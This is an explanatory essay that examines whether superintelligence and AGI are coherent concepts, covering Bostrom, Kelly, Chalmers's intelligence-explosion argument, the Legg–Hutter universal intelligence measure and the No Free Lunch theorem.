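# Is superintelligence a coherent and useful concept?

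## What do "superintelligence" and "AGI" mean, and what do the critics deny?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human performance in nearly all domains of interest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though writers and companies draw that line in different places. People who fear a catastrophe from AI rely heavily on both terms, as do companies that say they are building such systems. Critics reply that the terms are muddled, because intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have vastly more of, or because there will be no identifiable day on which AGI arrives. The best known of these critics are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who want people to think of AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity.

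### The definitions

The idea goes back at least to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good claimed that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than any person. Good argued that it could therefore design a better machine, which could do the same in turn, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Writers now more often speak of recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, opens its *Intelligence Explosion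 FAQ* with Good's passage.

That argument relies on only one of "all the intellectual activities", machine design. If it succeeds at all, it succeeds equally for a machine that outperforms every engineer but is very bad at poetry. So the term combined two ideas from the start, great breadth and the ability to build a successor, and a machine could have the second without the first.

By "superintelligence", most people now mean what the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014), an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition requires breadth as well as a large margin. Wikipedia's article *Superintelligence* gives the chess program Fritz as a contrast, since it plays far better than people do but can only play chess.

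The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it is strongest on problems that break into parts. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Collective superintelligence*, the whole must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Presumably a big company or a scientific discipline already counts as a current cognitive system, in which case hiring a few thousand more people would not be enough. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people, in practice, cannot do at all.

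*Superintelligent* (2016), a wiki entry edited by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, grades a machine's performance one domain at a time. The machine may be subhuman, roughly equal to humans, weakly superhuman (better than all people most of the time, and better than most people all of the time), strongly superhuman (better than everyone by a significant margin) or optimal (impossible to improve on). A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain, which is stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all". The optimal grade allows for domains such as noughts and crosses, where even a superintelligence cannot beat a careful person.

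The term AGI has a more commercial history. In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter also promises that if another project that OpenAI judges to be safety-conscious comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Whether AGI marks a recognisable point therefore has practical consequences, at least on paper.

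However, OpenAI has not kept to one definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is a different test from the charter's. Much economically valuable work is manual, so a program without a body could be smarter than everyone alive and still fail the charter's test. A system might also do most paid work competently and cheaply without being exceptionally intelligent.

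The definitions also differ on which humans a machine must beat, and by how much. Good's machine has to beat the cleverest person at each activity. The charter's has to beat "humans", which could mean the average worker or the best one. Any margin is enough for the charter, while Bostrom requires a large one. A system could therefore meet the charter's definition and still be far from superintelligent. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since given a more detailed definition of artificial superintelligence, and some computer scientists have proposed a formal measure of intelligence that would make such comparisons exact.

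### The normal technology view

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the phrase to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe how to treat it. In their view, AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They argue that a better AI method changes little by itself. Someone has to turn it into a product, people have to adopt the product, and organisations have to restructure around it. Each step has its own speed limit, so the large economic and social effects take decades. This view does not depend on AI progress stalling. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities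 are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, and they say that disappointment with a new model is no reason to adopt their view.

They discuss superintelligence only briefly. In outlining a future with advanced AI, they exclude "superintelligent" AI in a parenthesis, because they regard it as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* listed among its basic premises that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". The later claim is stronger. The earlier wording allows that superintelligence could be coherent under an unusual definition, whereas the guide implies that any coherent definition describes something impossible. The guide presents this premise as a basis for both their economic argument and their argument about safety.

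Narayanan and Kapoor propose to talk about capability and power instead of intelligence. Capability is the capacity to solve specified tasks, and power is the ability to change one's environment. Good tools give a person more power, so on this view the relevant rival to an advanced AI is always a human who also has AI, not a human alone. They write that modern humans are in a sense "superintelligent" compared with people before technology. They grant that humans are slow and that this is why machines win so easily at chess, but they think few other activities reward speed as much.

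### Four different charges

The guide's phrase combines two complaints, and opponents have tended to treat them together. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the most detailed reply, states the thesis as the claim that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". But superintelligence cannot be both on any single definition, because showing that something cannot exist requires knowing what it would be. Critics make at least four different complaints, and a good answer to one mostly doesn't answer the others.

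Some critics say that the word "superintelligence" has no clear meaning. Narayanan and Kapoor write, for instance, that intelligence is not well defined, particularly as a comparison between species, and that nobody can measure it on a one-dimensional scale. Answering this complaint requires a definition that lets a reader with a full description of a machine tell, at least roughly, whether the word applies to it. The definition can be clear even if no such machine ever exists, just as "unicorn" has a clear enough meaning although there are no unicorns.

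Some critics accept that the word "superintelligence" has a meaning but deny that anything could fit it. The standard example is forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, because such people already work close to the irreducible error, the part of a forecaster's error that no skill can remove given the available information. A better definition would not answer this objection. Answering it requires evidence about how far AI could surpass the best humans in each domain. The number of domains with little room for improvement matters because Bostrom's definition requires superiority in nearly all domains.

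A critic who objects to thresholds may accept that the term is clear and that what it describes is possible, and deny only that AI reaches it at a definite point. This objection applies mainly to AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that people will not necessarily know whether someone has built AGI even after it happens, in part because the concept is imprecise. A defender who wants a threshold would have to name a test beforehand and show that something important changes when a system passes it. But someone who believes in superintelligence can also agree that there is no definite threshold, as the AI Futures Project does. Its forecasts contain no discontinuities, only growth that becomes very fast.

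The final complaint is that "superintelligence" is a poor tool for thinking and planning, whatever its other merits. Narayanan and Kapoor say that reliance on "slippery concepts" has clouded reasoning about advanced AI, and that dropping "intelligence" and "superintelligence" altogether makes matters much clearer. To answer this complaint, a defender needs to identify a prediction or decision that improves when we use "superintelligence" instead of "capability" and "power."

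### Who holds what

Narayanan and Kapoor make all four complaints, some of which others had made earlier. In *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence wrote that a better definition of intelligence would have helped resolve the arguments in Bostrom's book. He thinks individual human intelligence is hard to separate from collective intelligence. The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects, in Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, that a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence does not become superhuman by solving problems faster, and that the label hides what people care about in being human. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi criticise writers who treat AGI less as a technology than as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve the impurities of human institutions.

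Bostrom, by contrast, defends the concept by appealing to human history. In a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that humanity owes its dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains, and that every invention has depended on them. Narayanan and Kapoor credit technology for that position instead. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology*. The group holds that intelligence is hard to compare between near equals but easy to compare between extremes, and that a future AI could be at the far extreme. Another long rebuttal, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2026.

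In November 2025 the two camps jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed on a working definition of "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, act autonomously and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything people can do, faster and at lower cost. They note that others call roughly the same thing superintelligence, or just AGI, and that these varying uses have caused substantial confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. They do not expect this, because they see any form of AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. They therefore think that no laboratory will reach it by scaling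 up a language model, and that the need for real-world feedback will limit the pace of progress.

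## Can one mind be smarter than another if intelligence has many dimensions?

People who argue that "superintelligence" has no clear meaning usually start from the fact that minds are good at different things. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. If there are many such abilities and no common unit for them, it is not obvious what it would mean for one mind to be smarter than another overall.

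### Kelly's objection

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued in the WIRED essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, better known as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, its title on his site The Technium, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension. He criticizes diagrams like the one in Bostrom's book, which put a small animal at the low end of a line and a genius near the high end. Kelly thinks such diagrams lead people to imagine intelligence as something like loudness, which one could turn up until it passed the human level. He compares a mind instead to a symphony, which varies in pitch, melody and tempo as well as volume.

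Kelly's main evidence comes from animals. He says that if intelligence were one quantity, we should be able to rank an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, and nobody can. Zoologists have metrics for many types of cognition but no single metric that covers them all. In Kelly's example, a squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much less intelligent than us in other ways. He adds that ranking species by intelligence is left over from the old idea of evolution as a ladder. He argues that every living species has been evolving for the same three billion years, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a human.

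The point about evolution doesn't help Kelly much, since two lineages can evolve for equally long and end up with very unequal abilities. The list of animals is better evidence. It doesn't rule out a single ranking that nobody has found, but the differences between these animals are large and run in different directions, so it seems fair to grant that no such ranking exists.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject a single scale running from animals through humans to machines, but for another reason as well: they think humans don't have a fixed place on it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they reject a biological conception of human ability and say that human intelligence is special because of our mastery of tools, including AI. Better AI therefore often raises human ability too, so they compare an AI with people who have AI to help them. This argument would still apply if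 intelligence were a single quantity, so answering Kelly's argument doesn't answer this one.

### Ranking without a single scale

Kelly accepts that minds can be compared one ability at a time. He says that squirrels exceed humans at one type of memory, and he describes each type of cognition as a continuum. Comparing single abilities is enough for one kind of overall comparison, which economists and decision theorists call dominance. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one.

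Take three systems and four abilities, with invented scores out of ten:

| System | Arithmetic | Planning | Language | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 9 | 3 |

A dominates B because it ties with B on language and beats it on everything else. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because A is better at arithmetic and recall while C is better at planning and language. The same is true of B and C, for the same reason.

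The obvious way to force a complete ranking is to give each ability a weight and add up the weighted scores. But then the ranking depends on the weights:

| Weights (arithmetic, planning, language, recall) | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 8.25 | 5.5 | 6.5 | A, C, B |
| 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% | 7.8 | 5.8 | 8.3 | C, A, B |
| 40%, 10%, 10%, 40% | 8.7 | 5.2 | 4.7 | A, B, C |

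C comes second, first or last depending on how much we value planning and language, though the three systems are the same in every row. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), raises this problem against any single score for general intelligence. They write that Model X might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

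A stays ahead of B in every row, however, and would do so for any positive weights, because it scores at least as high as B on every ability and higher on at least one. But if each of two systems is better at something, you can put either one on top by giving nearly all the weight to an ability at which it is better. So one system dominates another exactly when every choice of positive weights puts it ahead. Unlike a weighted sum, dominance doesn't require the scores on different abilities to share a unit.

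Many dimensions therefore rule out a complete ranking, one that orders any two minds without an arbitrary choice of weights, but one mind can still exceed another on every dimension. Kelly's inference fails because "smarter than humans" can have a clear meaning for some machines even if it has none for others. This holds however alien the machine is. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper about large language models as alien minds, similarly notes that earlier theories of machine intelligence allow an AI to be radically non-human and still comparable with humans on dimensions such as reasoning, planning and learning.

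A critic can still object to the list of abilities, because if we add a fifth ability at which B beats A, A no longer dominates B. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that there is no non-arbitrary way to list and weigh all the goals a mind could have and all the environments it could pursue them in. They also point out that our own list is parochial. Humans can't detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. With a long enough list, probably no mind dominates any very different mind.

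Bostrom's definition avoids this, because it tolerates a few exceptions and counts only "domains of interest". But humans have to decide which domains are of interest. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly objected that any measure of intelligence we devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it measures. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, the philosopher David Chalmers answers that an anthropocentric measure at least captures something humans care about, so a machine that scored far above us on it would still matter enormously. That seems right, since people who worry about advanced AI worry about what it could do to humans.

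### Would any machine dominate us?

A coherent concept may still have no instances. Suppose that two systems were equally likely to win on each ability, and that the result on one ability had no bearing on the others. The chance that one system outscored the other on every ability would be 1 in 8 with four abilities and about 1 in 524,000 with twenty. If the abilities were strongly correlated, this would be common even with a long list. The likelihood that one AI system beats another on everything therefore depends on whether their abilities rise together, and the ranking of existing models does change from one test to another.

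Kelly thinks no machine will ever outperform humans at everything we do. He bases this on an engineering maxim that you can't optimise every dimension and that a general-purpose unit can't outperform specialised ones. He draws an analogy with physical machines, which as a class beat humans at running, lifting and precise cutting, although no single machine beats an average human at everything.

However, trade-offs limit what a designer can do with fixed resources. A new phone is a compromise in every respect, but it has a faster processor, more memory and more storage than a desktop computer from 1995. To be better than humans on every dimension, a machine only has to beat us at each task, not the best specialist, and by Kelly's own account humans are compromises too. Software can also combine specialists more easily than physical machines can, since one program can call another that plays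 chess or does arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a person can use the same programs. That is true, but it again raises the question of how much the person adds.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more cautious version of Kelly's prediction. They expect "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others and makes errors that few humans would make. They say humans will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. They consider this mixed profile much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms us at virtually every intellectual task, and they would like to drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. But calling a superintelligence unlikely presupposes that we understand well enough what one would be.

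### Russell's chimpanzees

In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping advanced AI under control, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that if intelligence having many dimensions made it meaningless to call a machine smarter than humans, it would also be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Almost nobody accepts that conclusion about chimpanzees, so the inference must be wrong.

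This answers Kelly's one-line argument. Chimpanzee intelligence has many dimensions too, so Kelly would need some further difference between the two cases. Evidence about animals also suggests that the human lead is broad. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* describes a study in which researchers reviewed earlier work on simple tasks and found that people did better than animals on virtually all of them. That still leaves some exceptions, and humans devised the tasks. If Kelly is right about the acorns, we don't beat even squirrels on every dimension. But in ordinary speech we call people smarter despite a few such exceptions, and Bostrom's definition allows for them too.

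The comparison is weaker as a guide to future machines. Humans might have a broad lead over chimpanzees because the two brains share a basic design. Jessica Cantlon, who worked on the study, argues that small increases in processing power are enough to explain the major advances in human intelligence. If she is right, more capacity raised most abilities together, at least in primates. Believers in superintelligence will say that more computing power could do the same for machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can reply that machines aren't primates and that their abilities need not improve together. Russell's example can't settle this, because it shows only that one particular species can have a broad lead over another.

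Narayanan and Kapoor can also resist the comparison by attributing most of the human lead to tools and accumulated knowledge rather than better brains. Some psychologists hold a related view, the cultural intelligence hypothesis. It explains human distinctiveness by an unusual ability to learn from one another, which lets knowledge build up over generations (Cantlon 2024). Cantlon also reports that researchers haven't agreed on a general cognitive mechanism that makes humans unique. If the cultural hypothesis is right, comparing one unaided human with one machine would be misleading, since humans owe much of what they can do to other people. But chimpanzees couldn't catch up if we gave them our libraries, so the species still differ partly in their ability to learn socially. The hypothesis doesn't imply that only humans can have this ability.

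### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers tried to remove the word "intelligence" from the argument several years before Kelly wrote. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) reconstructs Good's case for an intelligence explosion and says that it assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. He defines superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which requires such a comparison. He then shows how to do without the assumption in a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence".

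He replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying: systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is a capacity we care about that rises with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H some specific kind of reasoning. G(x) is the amount of G that a system x has, expressed as a positive number, and G′(x) is the highest G of any system that x can create.

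1. Humans can create a system with more G than humans have. Call humans AI₀ and the new system AI₁, and let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1.
2. G "strictly tracks" G′. That is, if one system in this line of descent has more G than another, its G′ is greater by at least the same ratio. So G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀).
3. AI₀ was able to create AI₁, so G′(AI₀) ≥ G(AI₁). Hence AI₁ can create a system AI₂ with G(AI₂) ≥ δ × G(AI₁).
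4. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and its successors. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times the human level.
5. G "loosely tracks" H, which means that for any level of H there is a level of G high enough to guarantee it. So H also rises past any given level.

The conclusion holds only if nothing, such as a war or a decision not to build successors, stops the systems from using their capacities. It doesn't require the process to continue forever. If each generation improves G by 10 per cent, G reaches a hundred times the human level after 49 generations. If H needs a thousandfold increase in G to reach a level worth worrying about, that takes 73 generations.

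Chalmers weakens the requirements further. G and H need to correlate only within some type of system that we can build, not across all possible minds. G may also correlate with the ability to create systems with H instead of with H itself. He notes that being good at design probably doesn't make a system happy, but it might make the system good at designing happy ones.

This argument never ranks minds overall, so Kelly's objection doesn't apply to it directly. But it does need G to be a scalar, a quantity that a single number can express, and a similar objection applies to narrower abilities. Programming ability includes planning, debugging and speed, and one programmer may be better at planning while another is better at debugging. A narrower G would be easier to measure, but it would also be less likely to amplify itself, because building a better AI takes many skills. The choice of scale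 also matters. Any scale that puts systems in the right order counts as a measure of G under Chalmers's basic definition, but strict tracking concerns ratios, which change if we switch to a logarithmic scale, for example. He acknowledges that his original argument will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure of intelligence, so he restricts it to measures that fit our intuitive judgements reasonably well.

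The remaining issue is largely empirical. Step 2 is the claim that better designers produce proportionately better designs, generation after generation, and no definition can make that true. Chalmers calls the corresponding claim about intelligence the proportionality thesis. In his reply to commentators, he says the success of his arguments may depend largely on this thesis and on the structure of the space of possible intelligences, and he regrets that none of them focused on it. He also recounts a parody from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, and most people would reject it because they doubt that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who teach 10 per cent better. In *Against the singularity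 hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading philosophical defences, including Chalmers's, rely on growth assumptions without enough support.

Step 5 is empirical too. Chalmers considers how far cognitive capacities correlate a substantive open question, and he warns that correlations found among humans need not hold for artificial systems. He suspects that enough capacities will correlate with G to make an explosion interesting, though he finds a correlation with G more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. If nearly every important ability rose with G, the process would produce a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but if only a few did, it might produce a machine that is exceptionally good at writing software and mediocre at most other things.

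## Can general intelligence be given a single measure?

Any single score for intelligence has to weigh different abilities, and the choice of weights can change who ranks higher. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to set the weights that was meant to be independent of anyone's taste. If their proposal worked, intelligence could be measured by a single number.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

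Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and looked for what they had in common. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this precise, they describe every situation as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent, which can be a program or a person pressing keys, takes an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward. In chess, the observation would be the opponent's move, and the reward might come only after a win. The agent doesn't know the rules at the start, so it has to learn them as it goes. Its score is

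$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some fixed computer, called the reference machine.
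- 2 to the power of −K(μ) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

In words, the measure adds up how well the agent does in every possible environment and counts simple environments more than complicated ones.

Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. We think 10 is the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler. Weighting environments by simplicity rewards agents, on average, for reasoning this way. A simple environment isn't necessarily easy, though, and one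 with very elaborate rules is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

The measure ranks some simple cases sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which action has led to the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a person would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input. If not, a machine could outscore a human without being "smarter than a human" in the usual sense.

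The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment that could have produced its experience so far, giving more weight to simpler ones and to those that better predict that experience. It then works out the expected future reward of every possible course of action and takes the best. Legg and Hutter call AIXI a "super intelligent agent", and some researchers now base a definition of superintelligence on their measure.

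### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose there are only two environments. In Repeat, an agent earns rewards by pressing the same button as last time, and in Alternate, it earns them by switching buttons. Agent P expects a reward of 0.9 in Repeat and 0.3 in Alternate, while agent Q expects 0.5 in Repeat and 0.8 in Alternate.

The weights depend on how long a program each environment needs, which depends on the reference machine. Suppose one machine has a very short command for repetition, so that Repeat takes 1 bit and Alternate takes 3. On another machine, Repeat takes 3 bits and Alternate takes 1.

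| Reference machine | Weight of Repeat | Weight of Alternate | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.4875 | 0.35 |
| Second | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2625 | 0.4625 |

P is more intelligent under the first machine and Q under the second, although neither agent has changed. P scores higher whenever the weight of Repeat is more than 1.25 times the weight of Alternate.

Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if we give it a suitable translation program, so changing the reference machine changes the complexity of an environment by at most the length of that program. This difference matters little when we judge whether a very long sequence is simple or complex, but it can matter a lot here because complexity is in the exponent of each environment's weight. A translation program of only ten bits allows the weight to change by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter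 acknowledged that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if we choose among simple machines.

### Can we compute it, and which machine should we use?

Nobody can calculate a Legg–Hutter score exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every input. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason, so nobody can build it. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv, whose own proposal appears below, consider this a flaw because they want a definition to provide a metric for progress.

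Incomputability makes the measure hard to use but not incoherent, because a definition can make sense without giving us a practical test. Legg and Hutter compare their measure to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which requires that the sequence has no significant pattern. We can check for many patterns but not all of them, and people don't conclude that randomness is meaningless. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out one way to approximate the measure so that it can be tested. In an older test by José Hernández-Orallo, people complete sequences such as a, d, g, j, and the difficulty of each sequence is graded with a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time.

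The choice of reference machine is a much worse problem. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some choices make the measure produce absurd results, and they call Legg–Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective", even though Hutter co-invented the measure.

One of their proofs starts with the AIXI that is optimal for some ordinary reference machine. In a specially designed environment, taking the same first action as this AIXI leads to a reward of 0 forever ("hell"), and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever ("heaven"). A new reference machine can be chosen that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. The original AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999, even if it is a program that repeats the same action forever.

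They also show that AIXI can be made to behave stupidly. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, we can build an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives it no reward ever again once it deviates. If the reference machine makes this environment simple enough, the AIXI for that machine will follow the policy for as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. While it obeys, it sees exactly what it would see if deviating were safe, so it never discovers its mistake. This AIXI can score close to the minimum on the intelligence measure defined by an ordinary reference machine. Conversely, for any computable policy there is a reference machine whose measure gives it almost the maximum score, so even doing nothing can count as nearly perfect intelligence.

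*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that prediction doesn't have this problem. A program that only predicts a sequence sees the right answer each time, so a bad reference machine causes at most a fixed number of extra errors. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Giving AIXI an extra reason to explore helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as one way to do this. But a rigged measure would still rank the improved agent wrongly.

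Nobody has found a satisfactory rule for excluding unnatural reference machines, although Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. One attempt to find a natural average over all machines showed that none exists. Another option is to require that our machine and some standard machine can imitate each other using short programs, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. A short program for imitating the ordinary machine also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Leike and Hutter calculate that their hell-threatening machine needs only about ten extra bits to do this, if we want AIXI to obey whenever it expects a reward above 0.001.

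*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula.

The measure therefore gives a different scalar for each reference machine, and choosing the machine amounts to choosing how to weight the environments. Ranking agents by dominance doesn't solve this, because Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. For any agent, we can construct an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else. To say that one agent is better than another, we have to leave some environments out or give them very little weight.

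### No Free Lunch

Some critics think a much older result already rules out general intelligence. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that any two methods of searching for the best solution to a problem do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Majumdar (2026) states the corresponding result for learning in *The Relativity of AGI*, that all learning algorithms make the same expected error when averaged equally over every possible target.

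A program sees two binary digits and has to predict the third, so there are eight possible sequences. A program that always expects the second digit to repeat is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111. A program that always expects the digit to change is right for the other four. Every other rule also gets four right, because each opening pair is followed once by 0 and once by 1. If all eight sequences are equally likely, no predictor can be expected to do better than random guessing.

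The theorem depends on counting all problems equally, which makes nearly all of them noise. For instance, fewer than one in a thousand sequences of 100 binary digits can come from a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence. Failure on sequences that start with a pattern and then break it cancels out success on the rare sequences that keep it.

The world has a great deal of structure. Objects keep their shape, the seasons return, and the same disease tends to produce similar symptoms in different people. Suppose that in our example digits repeat three times out of four. The first program is then right 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent, so we can call the first one better without paradox. Nobody can prove that the world will stay regular, but we all rely on its doing so.

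When a critic used the No Free Lunch theorem against Legg and Hutter's measure, they replied that the theorem doesn't apply because their measure doesn't weight all environments equally. They allowed that some more general theorem might limit how high a computable agent could score, but they knew of none. No Free Lunch does show that a useful single measure has to favour some problems over others, since every agent would get the same score on one that treated all logically possible problems alike.

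### Are humans general?

Goldfeder et al. (2026) go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, arguing that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way, so we shouldn't define AGI by reference to humans.

They say that evolution made us good at what we needed for survival, which is why walking feels easy to us but is hard for machines, while chess is the reverse. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human chess player, is not good at chess compared with modern programs, which are not especially hard to write, and that we think he is brilliant only because the rest of us are so bad at it.

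They then require any definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent with its own claim to generality, and possible to assess. They argue from the No Free Lunch theorems that definitions covering every computable task, including Legg and Hutter's, aren't feasible. They also argue that a system with finite energy can either concentrate on a few tasks or spread itself over infinitely many, with the energy for each falling towards zero. Definitions that only aim to match humans fail the consistency requirement, because on this view humans aren't general.

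The use of No Free Lunch here seems mistaken. If all problems count equally, the theorem implies that a person is no more general than a chess program, and no more specialised, so it can't show that humans are unusually narrow. The argument about energy is better, but it assumes that every task needs its own share. Reading helps with law, medicine and cooking, and a system doesn't need to spend energy learning to read separately for each. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but warn that it can hurt when they compete. Which effect is bigger depends on the real tasks involved, so a theorem about all possible tasks can't settle it.

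LeCun made the claim about humans before the paper appeared. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed. According to the paper, they argued that the human brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

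Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they do distinguish universal intelligence, the ability to act well in all computable environments, from general intelligence in Hassabis's sense, the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough resources. They think humans have neither. Even if the brain is equivalent to a general-purpose computer, which they don't consider obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention. We can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and we feel general because we can't see the problems we are missing.

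They are right that Hassabis's criterion is too weak. A cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, and nobody thinks this makes it as intelligent as a person. But their own criterion is too strong to be useful. Any physical system can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, so if that makes humans narrow, every physical system is narrow. People who call humans general usually mean that we can learn to do an unusually wide range of the things we have reason to do, and neither side denies that we can.

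The paper also gives little support to people who doubt that superintelligence is possible. It proposes replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. This covers more tasks than Bostrom's definition, which allows some exceptions, but the system only has to be able to learn the tasks and doesn't need to be good at all of them already. The paper also predicts that the system will consist of many specialised parts, arguing that the AI that folds our proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". Together, these specialists could still be better than humans at everything.

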